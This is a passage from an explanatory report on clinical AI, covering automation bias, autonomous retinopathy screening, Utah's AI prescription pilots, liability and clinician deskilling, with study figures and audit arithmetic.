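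The formula also leaves out false alarms. Suppose another 900 women have no cancer, and the AI wrongly flags 90 of them. The clinician dismisses 80% of these flags, which leaves 18, and wrongly recalls 2% of the 810 women the AI cleared, which adds about 16. Together, the clinician and AI recall 34 healthy women, compared with 90 for the AI alone. So when u is 0.30, they find 1.5 fewer cancers than the AI alone but recall 56 fewer healthy women. In real screening, far fewer than one woman in ten has cancer, so they would avoid many more recalls for the same number of additional missed cancers.

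A clinician who becomes more sceptical of the AI's flags will probably dismiss more correct flags as well as more false ones.

### What older software did to mammogram readers

Before the current generation of AI, many hospitals used computer-aided detection (CAD), which marked suspicious areas on mammograms. In a British trial, 50 readers interpreted 180 mammograms with and without CAD, and CAD made no significant difference to their average sensitivity or specificity.

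*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined what readers do when the software misses a cancer, which had happened too rarely in the trial to study. The researchers assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers. The software had marked only ten of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place on 11 and put no marks on the other nine. Twenty readers from the trial interpreted the cases with the software's marks. They missed so many cancers that the researchers asked 19 other readers to interpret the same cases without the marks, to see whether the cancers were too difficult to detect.

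| Cancers | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 | 52% | 68% |

The difference was largest for the unmarked cancers. Some of these were probably impossible to see on a mammogram, but the gap remained when Alberdi and colleagues excluded six that experienced readers judged invisible. Readers with CAD found 33% of the other unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

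The comparison has weaknesses. The two groups were different people, and the researchers couldn't assign them at random because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The software also missed two-thirds of the cancers, about twice the usual share in the trial, and nobody had warned the readers. Some didn't notice, and five of the ten who returned a questionnaire thought the marks were more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

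Alberdi and colleagues offer much the same two explanations as for the spellchecker: clinicians search less carefully, and a missing mark falsely reassures them. They note that relying on the absence of marks can be reasonable. An earlier evaluation found that the software put about two marks on the average case, so its marks meant little, but an image without any was quite likely to be normal. However, this habit, though sensible for most images, makes the software's misses harder to catch.

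Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the original trial and found that its average result apparently concealed opposite effects. With CAD, the 44 less discriminating readers' detection of the 45 easy cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points, or less than one cancer per reader. The six most discriminating readers' detection of the 15 difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points, or about two cancers per reader. The best writers in the experiment with Word lost their advantage in a similar way.

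This finding is tentative, despite its precise figures. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after seeing where CAD seemed to help or harm, and the loss comes from six readers. They picked the best readers by their results without CAD, so some of the six may have done well in those readings by luck. They think luck is unlikely to explain much, because readers' overall ability did not correlate significantly with their sensitivity.

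### Planted ratings

In a later experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when software proposes a conclusion instead of marking a place on the image. They gave radiologists ratings on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the ratings came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made them up.

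*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, all three experience groups rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers got 19.8% right, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%.

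These effects are large, and experience protected the radiologists only partly. But the study compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done on the same mammograms with no suggestion. If they would have rated 60% correctly on their own, for example, part of the gap would be the benefit of good advice and only the rest would be harm from bad advice. The suggestions were also wrong unusually often, in 30% of the later cases, after a run of correct ones designed to win the radiologists' confidence.

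### Experiments with current AI

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they assessed the same mammograms with a commercial AI product while a camera tracked their eyes. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

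The readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on the cancers that the AI missed. If these values applied to the earlier example, the pair would find 92.6 cancers at the higher value of u and 89.4 at the lower one, which is slightly fewer than the 90 the AI would find alone. The AI missed far more of the cancers in this test set than it would in normal use, so readers might behave differently in a clinic.

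Without AI, the readers correctly cleared only 21% of these healthy women, so the mammograms must have looked suspicious to people too. With AI, they cleared 39%, even though the software had marked something, possibly because the marks came with scores and a low score reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers recommended recall without AI, but only two did with it.

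Both results could have a simpler explanation. The readers always worked without AI first, so they may have become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, which would reduce their false alarms and their sensitivity. A group that read the cases twice without AI would have shown whether this happened.

The eye-tracking results don't settle how the AI influenced the readers. On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with the AI, compared with 0.47 without it. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane argues that readers missed these cancers because their search contracted. He may be right, but a 6% drop in fixations is small next to a fall of 32 percentage points in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided against recall. Reports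 of the study also differ on how long each fixation lasted. The conference abstract by Taib and colleagues reports shorter fixations on the false alarms, whereas AuntMinnie's report on the full paper gives shorter fixations on the missed cancers.

False alarms can mislead readers in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked a normal vessel, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 without AI. Moderately experienced readers did so in 14, down from 18, and very experienced readers in 19 both with and without AI. Experience protected readers more here than it did against the planted mammogram ratings, possibly because an expert can recognise a harmless vessel shape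 once a mark draws her attention to it. But each level had very few readers, so one unusually cautious expert could change the result for that level considerably.

### Wrong advice from a language model

Language models explain their advice in prose, which may make their mistakes more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

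Assessors scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

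The effect of each error was probably larger than the average difference, because three of the cases were the same for both groups. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference on the other three would be about 28 points. Some physicians also didn't see the errors, because only about 70% in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

It is less certain that the whole difference was harm. The comparison group had error-free advice, so the other physicians lost its help as well as receiving misleading advice. The trial had no group without AI to separate the two. A simulated study of 223 health professionals did have a baseline. As *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes it, correct AI support made a right decision about ten times as likely, while wrong support pushed accuracy significantly below what the professionals achieved without it.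 (The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability can't rise tenfold unless it starts at 10% or less.)

Newer language models may make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4o. That would raise s, the AI's own accuracy, but wouldn't necessarily make physicians better at spotting the remaining mistakes. Physicians might get worse at it if long runs of good advice made checking seem pointless.

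Some studies measure automation bias in a way that can exaggerate it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counted any response that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, even if the resident would have made the same mistake without the AI.

Commission errors also occur outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots. Clinicians rejected the other three-quarters of the wrong labels, so their checking had considerable value but was far from complete.

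### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians can also rely on AI too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, defines "algorithmic aversion" as the rejection of an algorithm's information and describes it as the opposite of automation bias.

In the earlier example, the AI flags 90 cancers and misses ten, so a one-point drop in a adds nine times as many missed cancers as a one-point drop in u. If the clinician's acceptance of correct flags drops from 95% to 85%, the pair misses nine more cancers, compared with one more if the share of the AI's misses that she finds drops by ten points. Training that made clinicians generally suspicious of a good AI tool could therefore do more harm than good.

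Frequent false alarms are an obvious reason for readers to reject AI advice. Suppose 1,000 women attend screening, eight of them have cancer, and CAD puts two marks on the average case. Even if it marks every cancer once in each of two views, only 16 of its 2,000 marks are correct. A reader who dismisses nearly all the marks will nearly always be right, but she may also dismiss the 16 correct ones. In the experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, readers failed to recall 19% of the cancers that CAD had marked correctly, while readers without CAD missed 10% of the same cancers. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so it doesn't show that the marks made readers worse, but there is no sign that they helped.

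Gadala and colleagues describe several ways false alarms can lead to missed targets. Users may learn to ignore alarms altogether, or obvious mistakes may make them discount correct warnings. A real target may also appear in a place where the software often raises false alarms. In one mammography study, readers missed more possible cancers even in unmarked areas when the software produced more false marks.

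Silly mistakes can damage trust in AI more than their frequency warrants. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and AI officer quoted by Knowable Magazine, says that when software makes a silly false alarm, radiologists may conclude that it isn't smart and dismiss it. But an AI system can fail on an easy image and still be good at difficult ones, whereas a person who made such a mistake would probably be bad at the whole task.

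A warning is also easier to judge when the clinician knows the reason for it. Langlotz says physicians override about half the warnings they get from older rule-based software, for example about drug interactions. This figure doesn't measure how many overrides were mistakes, since some warnings may not have mattered for the patient. A doctor can check a drug warning against what she knows about the drugs. But a neural network typically gives no reasons, so a radiologist who sees nothing at the marked spot has to decide whether the AI is wrong or has detected something she can't see.

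Clinicians can also miss correct advice by never asking for it. In the trial in Pakistan, physicians with error-free recommendations still chose the wrong first diagnosis in almost one case in ten, and some of them had not consulted ChatGPT at all. An American trial of GPT-4 with 50 physicians found a bigger gap between the model's performance and that of physicians using it. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access to the model scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those without it, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. These results don't distinguish physicians who read good advice and rejected it from those who didn't ask the right question.

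There is less direct evidence on clinicians rejecting correct AI advice than on automation bias, because most experimenters plant wrong advice and count how often people follow it. To measure rejection equally well, they would need cases where the AI is right and most clinicians are initially wrong, and a record of whether the clinicians change their minds. One group of researchers recorded such changes in a study of the order in which readers see AI output.

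### Before, during or after the clinician's judgement

A hospital can show the AI's output before the clinician starts reading, while she is reading, or after she has reached a judgement. The evidence comes from separate studies with different readers and software, so it doesn't support a precise ranking of the three options.

Showing the AI's output only after the clinician has searched unaided keeps it from influencing the search. Pesapane recommends this order to trainees as the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. That is his professional opinion, not a trial result, but it fits the formula, because a clinician who has already found a cancer that the AI missed can lose it only by changing her mind.

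A clinician may well change her assessment after seeing an AI's advice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing the AI's output and gave reasons for any changes. When they changed a rating, they were about equally likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, that they trusted it more than their first judgement, or that they had another or unclear reason. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. An overlooked finding is a good reason to change a rating because the resident can check it in the image, which she can't do when she relies on trust alone.

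The order also has to be built into the procedure. Alberdi and colleagues told their readers to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the software's marks, yet the readers still did badly on the cancers the software missed. They gave a single recall decision with the marks available. Asking them to record a decision before they saw the marks would have made the unaided reading harder to skip and shown which readers changed their minds, but it would have added time to every case.

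AI marks shown during reading can direct radiologists' attention to the right places. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, which the researchers regarded as a more efficient search. It is more efficient when the AI has marked the cancer, but if the cancer is elsewhere in the breast, spending less time there could have the effect Taib and colleagues found.

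Software can also show its output only when the reader asks about a particular spot. In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists read 120 cases with and without such a system. They could click on a location to see whether the software had found anything there and how suspicious it was. Their detection improved significantly with the system (p = 0.012), and their reading times were not significantly longer. The reader does the whole search herself, and the software helps her judge what she finds. It can't alert her to a cancer she never notices, which is the main purpose of ordinary marks. According to RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, the team behind the 2025 eye-tracking study is also comparing AI information shown on request with information shown when a case opens.

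Showing clinicians the AI's conclusion before they reach their own looks like the riskiest order, although the evidence is indirect. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists could see the suggested rating before committing to their own, and most of them made errors when the suggestion was wrong. No group saw the same suggestions afterwards, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect was due to the order. A strong warning might counteract some of it. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a strong message about the software's mistakes reduced over-reliance, but a milder one had no effect.

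An AI suggestion made early in a consultation can affect what evidence the doctor gathers as well as how the doctor interprets it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a sign of over-reliance in a randomised study where physicians saw AI suggestions while still asking questions and forming hypotheses. A radiologist who doubts an AI mark can look at the same image again, but a doctor who settles on heart failure too early may never ask about the long flight that would have suggested a blood clot.

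## How errors are caught when no clinician checks each case

Automated AI needs safeguards against error because no clinician checks each case. Some act before the software gives a result, by limiting which patients and images it handles. Others act afterwards, when a specialist examines the patients it flags or an auditor rechecks some of those it clears. Screening for diabetic retinopathy combines both kinds. The disease damages the retina and can cause blindness, but doctors can treat it well if they find it early.

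### From camera to referral

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. Ordinary staff at a primary care clinic operate it. In the trial that led to its authorisation, screening worked as follows:

1. Staff checked that the patient was at least 22, had diabetes and had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.
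2. The operator took two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision.
3. One algorithm checked within seconds whether the photographs showed the right area and were clear enough. After three failed attempts, the operator widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and tried up to three more times.
4. A second algorithm looked for signs such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and combined them into one result: more than mild retinopathy detected, or not detected.

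If the AI detects disease, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. American guidelines recommend that other patients be checked again in a year. The result is available during the visit and goes straight into the patient's health record, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

### The 2018 trial and later results

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, report results from 900 people at ten American primary care sites. The operators had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training. To establish who really had the disease, professional photographers took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded them without seeing the software's results. For the 819 people with both a software result and a complete expert grading, the results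 were:

| Software's result | More than mild retinopathy | No or mild retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |

The reported sensitivity was 87.2% and the specificity 90.7%. The specificity is slightly higher than the value calculated from the table because the researchers corrected for having recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes. The software could read the photographs of 96.1% of people with a complete expert grading.

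The maker paid for the trial, but an outside company blocked its access to the software and results until the trial ended. Sensitivity was lower than the 97% that a nearly identical system had reached in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to less experienced photographers and stricter expert grading, so a clinic shouldn't expect its own staff to match the laboratory figure.

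The software flagged 37 of the 38 people whose sight was under threat according to the expert photographs. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found between 33% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended, so for many patients the alternative to the software is no examination.

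*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports on three more recent trials of another system, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients. These were validation studies run with the maker's involvement, and they did not track patients in everyday use. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a larger evaluation of another system, EyeArt, on 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in the English national programme, where sensitivity was 95.7%. This figure can't be compared directly with IDx-DR's because the patients and the definition of disease were different.

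The maker of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. To know how well it works in those clinics, someone would have to re-examine patients it had cleared.

### What each safeguard catches

| Safeguard | Errors it can catch | Errors it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on who enters | Use on patients the software wasn't tested on | Mistakes on eligible patients |
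| Image-quality check | Results based on blurred or badly aimed photographs | Misreadings of clear photographs, and disease outside the frame |
| Abstention on uncertain cases | Mistakes on borderline cases | Confident mistakes |
| Cautious threshold | Missed disease with a middling score | Missed disease with a very low score |
| Referral of positives | False flags | Missed disease |
| Random audit | Frequent mistakes, including missed disease | Most individual mistakes, because few cases are in the sample |
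| Follow-up of outcomes | Mistakes that later harm a patient, even if no image showed the disease | Mistakes in patients who don't come back |

The trial excluded people with floaters, blurred vision or lasting loss of sight, who need to see a doctor whatever the photographs show. A clinic can apply the same limits, but only if it asks about symptoms and the patient mentions them. These limits also don't help detect diseases the software isn't designed to find. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software cleared six of them. A patient with a clear result may wrongly conclude that her eyes are healthy.

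Rejecting a poor image protects the patient only if the clinic then refers her. The software could not read the photographs of 33 people in the trial, and ten of them had more than mild retinopathy. If a clinic referred everyone with unreadable photographs, 183 of the 208 people with this level of disease would reach a specialist (88%), compared with 173 (83%) if it sent those 33 people home.

IDx-DR had no "uncertain" result for readable photographs in the trial. A system that abstains withholds its result when the score is close to the threshold and passes the case to a person. This works if the software's mistakes cluster near the threshold. Developers have to test whether they do, because software can give an unfamiliar image a very high or low score and still be wrong. If the system abstains often, clinicians also have to do much of the work themselves.

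A lower threshold for flagging patients leads to fewer missed cases but more false flags, which a specialist can correct. Suppose a lower threshold in the trial had caught ten of the 25 missed cases and wrongly flagged another 60 people. Specialists would have had to examine 308 patients instead of 238. The extra examinations may be worthwhile, but not where patients already wait months for an appointment.

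Referral also depends on patients turning up. If 40% of the 173 correctly flagged people skipped their appointment, 69 would go without treatment, many more than the 25 the software missed. Screening on the spot solves an earlier part of this problem, getting patients screened in the first place. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial in which automated screening raised screening completion among young people with diabetes to 100%.

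Follow-up is the slowest way to catch errors. If a patient loses sight two years after a clear result, the software may have missed the disease, or the disease may have developed since. A clinician who reads every image notices disagreements with the software daily, but automated use removes this feedback.

### How much an audit can show

In a random audit, an expert rechecks a sample of cases. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

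(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Three hundred cases without an error support the claim that the error rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support the claim that it is below 0.1%. A single error in 300 cases raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

The rule holds only if the auditor would recognise every error, and she may not if she looks only at photographs. In the retinopathy trial, cross-sectional scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people. The expert readers identified only six of them from photographs, even though the readers had better photographs than the software did.

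A low error rate among cleared patients can also hide very poor software if the disease is rare. Suppose 0.5% of the people screened have a disease, and the software flags people at random. Only 0.5% of the people it clears have the disease, so an audit of 300 of them has a 22% chance of finding no errors.

The share of people with the disease whom the software misses is the error rate that matters to patients. To show that it is below 10%, an auditor needs at least 30 people with the disease, all correctly flagged. If 0.5% of those screened have the disease, finding 30 means examining about 6,000 people chosen at random from everyone screened. Retinopathy is much easier to audit because it is more common. About 19% of people in the trial had it, excluding the extra high-risk recruits, so a sample of about 155 would include 30 with the disease. An auditor can find mistakes faster by rechecking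 cases that scored just below the threshold, but the 3/n rule doesn't apply to a sample chosen that way.

An audit also goes out of date when the equipment changes. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a newer version of the retinal software, which uses a cheaper handheld camera. This camera takes one photograph of each eye instead of two, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. The maker funded a new trial at eight primary care sites in 2023. A clinic that changes cameras should likewise start a new count. If only 100 of its 3,000 clean audits used the new camera, the bound for that camera is 3%, not 0.1%.

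Changes in patients can have the same effect. Of the 73 people whose results the researchers couldn't analyse in the 2018 trial, nearly half had a clouded lens or one that graders couldn't assess, compared with about a tenth of the other participants. A clinic that starts seeing older patients should expect more unreadable photographs.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing a gradual withdrawal of human review. In January 2026, it announced a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The state waived its own rules against this, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

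The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the software to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed the drug. The software may not start new drugs, change treatment or renew controlled substances. The original list of drugs it could renew had 192 entries, from vitamins to antidepressants and blood thinners, and the state has since dropped two drugs.

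The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or label, and the software compares the photo with a prescription database. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent tests. If everything fits the guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy, and from then on they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Press accounts differ from these terms. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the first limit as 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes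 a 10% sample in the second phase.

Physicians would catch few individual mistakes in the last phase. If the software issued 1,000 renewals a month, they would review 50 to 100 of them, and any dangerous renewal would have a 90 to 95% chance of going unreviewed. Collecting 300 audited cases would take three to six months.

After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician approving each renewal. Over the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the other 9% they wanted more information, and a second physician looked at the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians approved the renewal in 97% of cases. The software referred the remaining 28% of requests to physicians, who considered the referral overly cautious about a third of the time.

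The method behind the 97% figure favors the software. Second physicians looked only at cases the first had questioned, so their opinions could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent evaluation. More importantly, the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new drug and it wasn't in the database, the reviewer probably wouldn't know about it either. In May the state considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records, and it later listed better use of records among its improvements to the pilot.

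Utah tells companies to compare how often the AI and physicians disagree with how often physicians disagree with each other, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. This is sensible because a disagreement doesn't show who was wrong. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports similar rates for the two. But two physicians with the same incomplete information can agree and both be wrong.

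After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the AI would be safe on its own, because physicians were still authorising every renewal.

The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had begun. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the board asked in April for an immediate suspension, arguing that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment. The state refused but set up a joint working group with the board.

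The agreement with Doctronic lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. In a later pilot with a company called Legion, physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% would fail this test if the state counted requests for more information as disagreements. Even Legion's test is less strict than it sounds, because four disagreements in the first 250 requests would pass but are compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.7%.

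In October 2026 Utah let software from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. Physicians check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out and for the next 400 patients afterwards, then at least 10% each month. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees these reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Nolla's software makes a bigger decision than Doctronic's, but its mistakes are likely to do less harm. An undetected mistake with a blood thinner could cause serious bleeding, whereas the most likely side effects of the acne drugs are redness, dryness and peeling.

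### Who answers for an error

With assistive AI, the clinician examines the case and makes the decision, so she is the natural person to answer for it. The maker may share the blame if the software was defective, and the hospital may share it if it gave her too little time to check. With automated AI, no clinician makes the decision, and there are arguments for holding each of the clinician, the maker and the hospital responsible.

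The case for holding the maker liable is that it trained the software, chose the threshold and can see errors from many clinics at once. It can also insure against errors and spread the cost over all its customers. The maker of the retinal system accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls an exceptional arrangement. The objection is that the maker can't control a dirty camera or a lost referral. If it had to pay for every miss, it might also set the threshold so low that specialists had to examine many healthy people.

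Unlike the maker, the clinic controls which patients are screened, how staff take the photographs and whether flagged patients get an appointment. But a small practice can't inspect the software, and may need years to collect enough cases for a useful audit.

If the clinician is held responsible, the patient has a familiar person to complain to, and the state can withdraw the clinician's licence. A clinician who knows the patient may also notice that a result doesn't fit the patient's symptoms. But if the clinician had to answer for every clear result, she would have good reason to recheck each image, and the clinic would lose most of the benefit of automation.

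Utah's agreement separates these roles. A physician's name appears on each renewal, but the state won't discipline her for relying on the AI if she did nothing more and had no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the AI. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, nevertheless considers the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries. The state has since asked for changes to the terms to clarify liability.

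It seems fairest to hold each party responsible for what it controls. The maker should be responsible if the software misreads a clear photograph of an eligible patient. The clinic should be responsible if it screened someone with floaters or never sent the referral, and the clinician if the patient told her about failing sight and she relied on the negative result anyway. But some misses happen even when everyone does their job, since the retinal software missed about one case in eight in its own trial. Patients affected by such misses might receive no compensation if they had to prove fault, which is a good reason for the maker to accept liability by contract for misses, as the retinal company does.

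Clinicians may eventually also be held responsible for not using AI. Tambone and colleagues propose the term "professional exigibility" for the point when a validated tool is so established and accessible that professionals can reasonably be expected to consider it. A clinic that has a retinal camera but leaves half its patients with diabetes unscreened might then have to explain why.

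## Skill loss in experienced clinicians

A clinician who uses AI every day still has to work without it sometimes, for example when the system is down or she moves to a hospital that hasn't bought it. Nearly all the direct evidence on how well experienced clinicians then perform comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining as she withdraws it. The detection software is assistive because it only draws a box on her screen around anything that looks like a polyp, and she decides whether it is one and whether to remove it.

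### How a trained skill could decline

If an endoscopist becomes worse at finding adenomas without the software, there are at least four possible reasons, and they would leave different traces.

An endoscopist who usually works with AI may have had too little practice at finding polyps without it, so that she no longer recognises the subtle ones. People trained to fly on instruments lost procedural skills in a similar way after four months without flying. If lack of practice is the cause, the loss should grow with the time since she last worked without AI, and she should miss subtle polyps in recorded colonoscopies even when she tries her hardest.

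Or she may recognise polyps as well as ever but search less thoroughly. An eye tracker or a record of how quickly she withdrew the camera could reveal this. If a colleague showed her a short clip containing an adenoma she had missed, she would probably spot it.

An endoscopist who has lost confidence in her own judgment will look at a polyp and leave it alone because no AI detection box confirms her suspicion. An eye tracker would show her gaze resting on the polyp before moving on, and she might also ask colleagues for second opinions more often.

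Finally, she may watch the whole screen but have become used to waiting for the software's boxes to prompt her. If so, the misses should begin as soon as the boxes disappear and stop after she has worked steadily without the software for a while. A skill lost through lack of practice would probably take longer to come back.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two experiments that give some support to the explanations involving searching and attention. In one, endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had polyp-detection software. In the other, people found fewer breast cancers on mammograms when they expected help from a computer. Both measured behaviour only while the software was on or expected, so they show how a bad habit might start but not whether it lasts.

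### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń and colleagues looked for a lasting effect in routine practice. Four Polish endoscopy centres installed polyp-detection software between late November and mid-December 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the software was on for some days and off for others, on a random schedule. The researchers reviewed records of diagnostic colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after installation. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after installation to give the endoscopists time to get used to the software.

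The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

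In a commentary published with the study, gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling", according to Scimex. If he is right, limiting AI to an assistive role does not by itself protect clinicians' skills. The endoscopists handled the camera, looked at every part of the bowel they exposed and made every decision, but they still got worse. This would contradict Oettl and colleagues, who argue that worries about deskilling become legitimate only once a task is completely automated.

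Lack of practice is an unlikely cause, because the endoscopists kept working without AI on many days, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. A change in how they searched is more plausible, but the researchers had no eye-tracking data and no record of how long the endoscopists took to withdraw the camera. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, said they couldn't tell whether the doctors saw less or examined patients differently, according to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*. They also didn't test whether the decline was reversible.

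### Other explanations for the fall

The detection rate on days when the software was on is the hardest figure to explain by deskilling. Over the same three months, using AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%). That is higher than the rate on days without it, but lower than the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any software. In 20 earlier randomised trials, AI had raised the detection rate by about eight points on average, so one would have expected about 36%.

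This could mean that the endoscopists had become so much less attentive that the boxes could not make up for it. Or something unrelated to AI, such as a change in the patients, could have lowered the rate on all days, with the software making up part of the loss. In that case, the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is weak evidence of lost skill. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, and even the advantage of AI days over other days is uncertain. The gap is 2.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.5 to 7.5.

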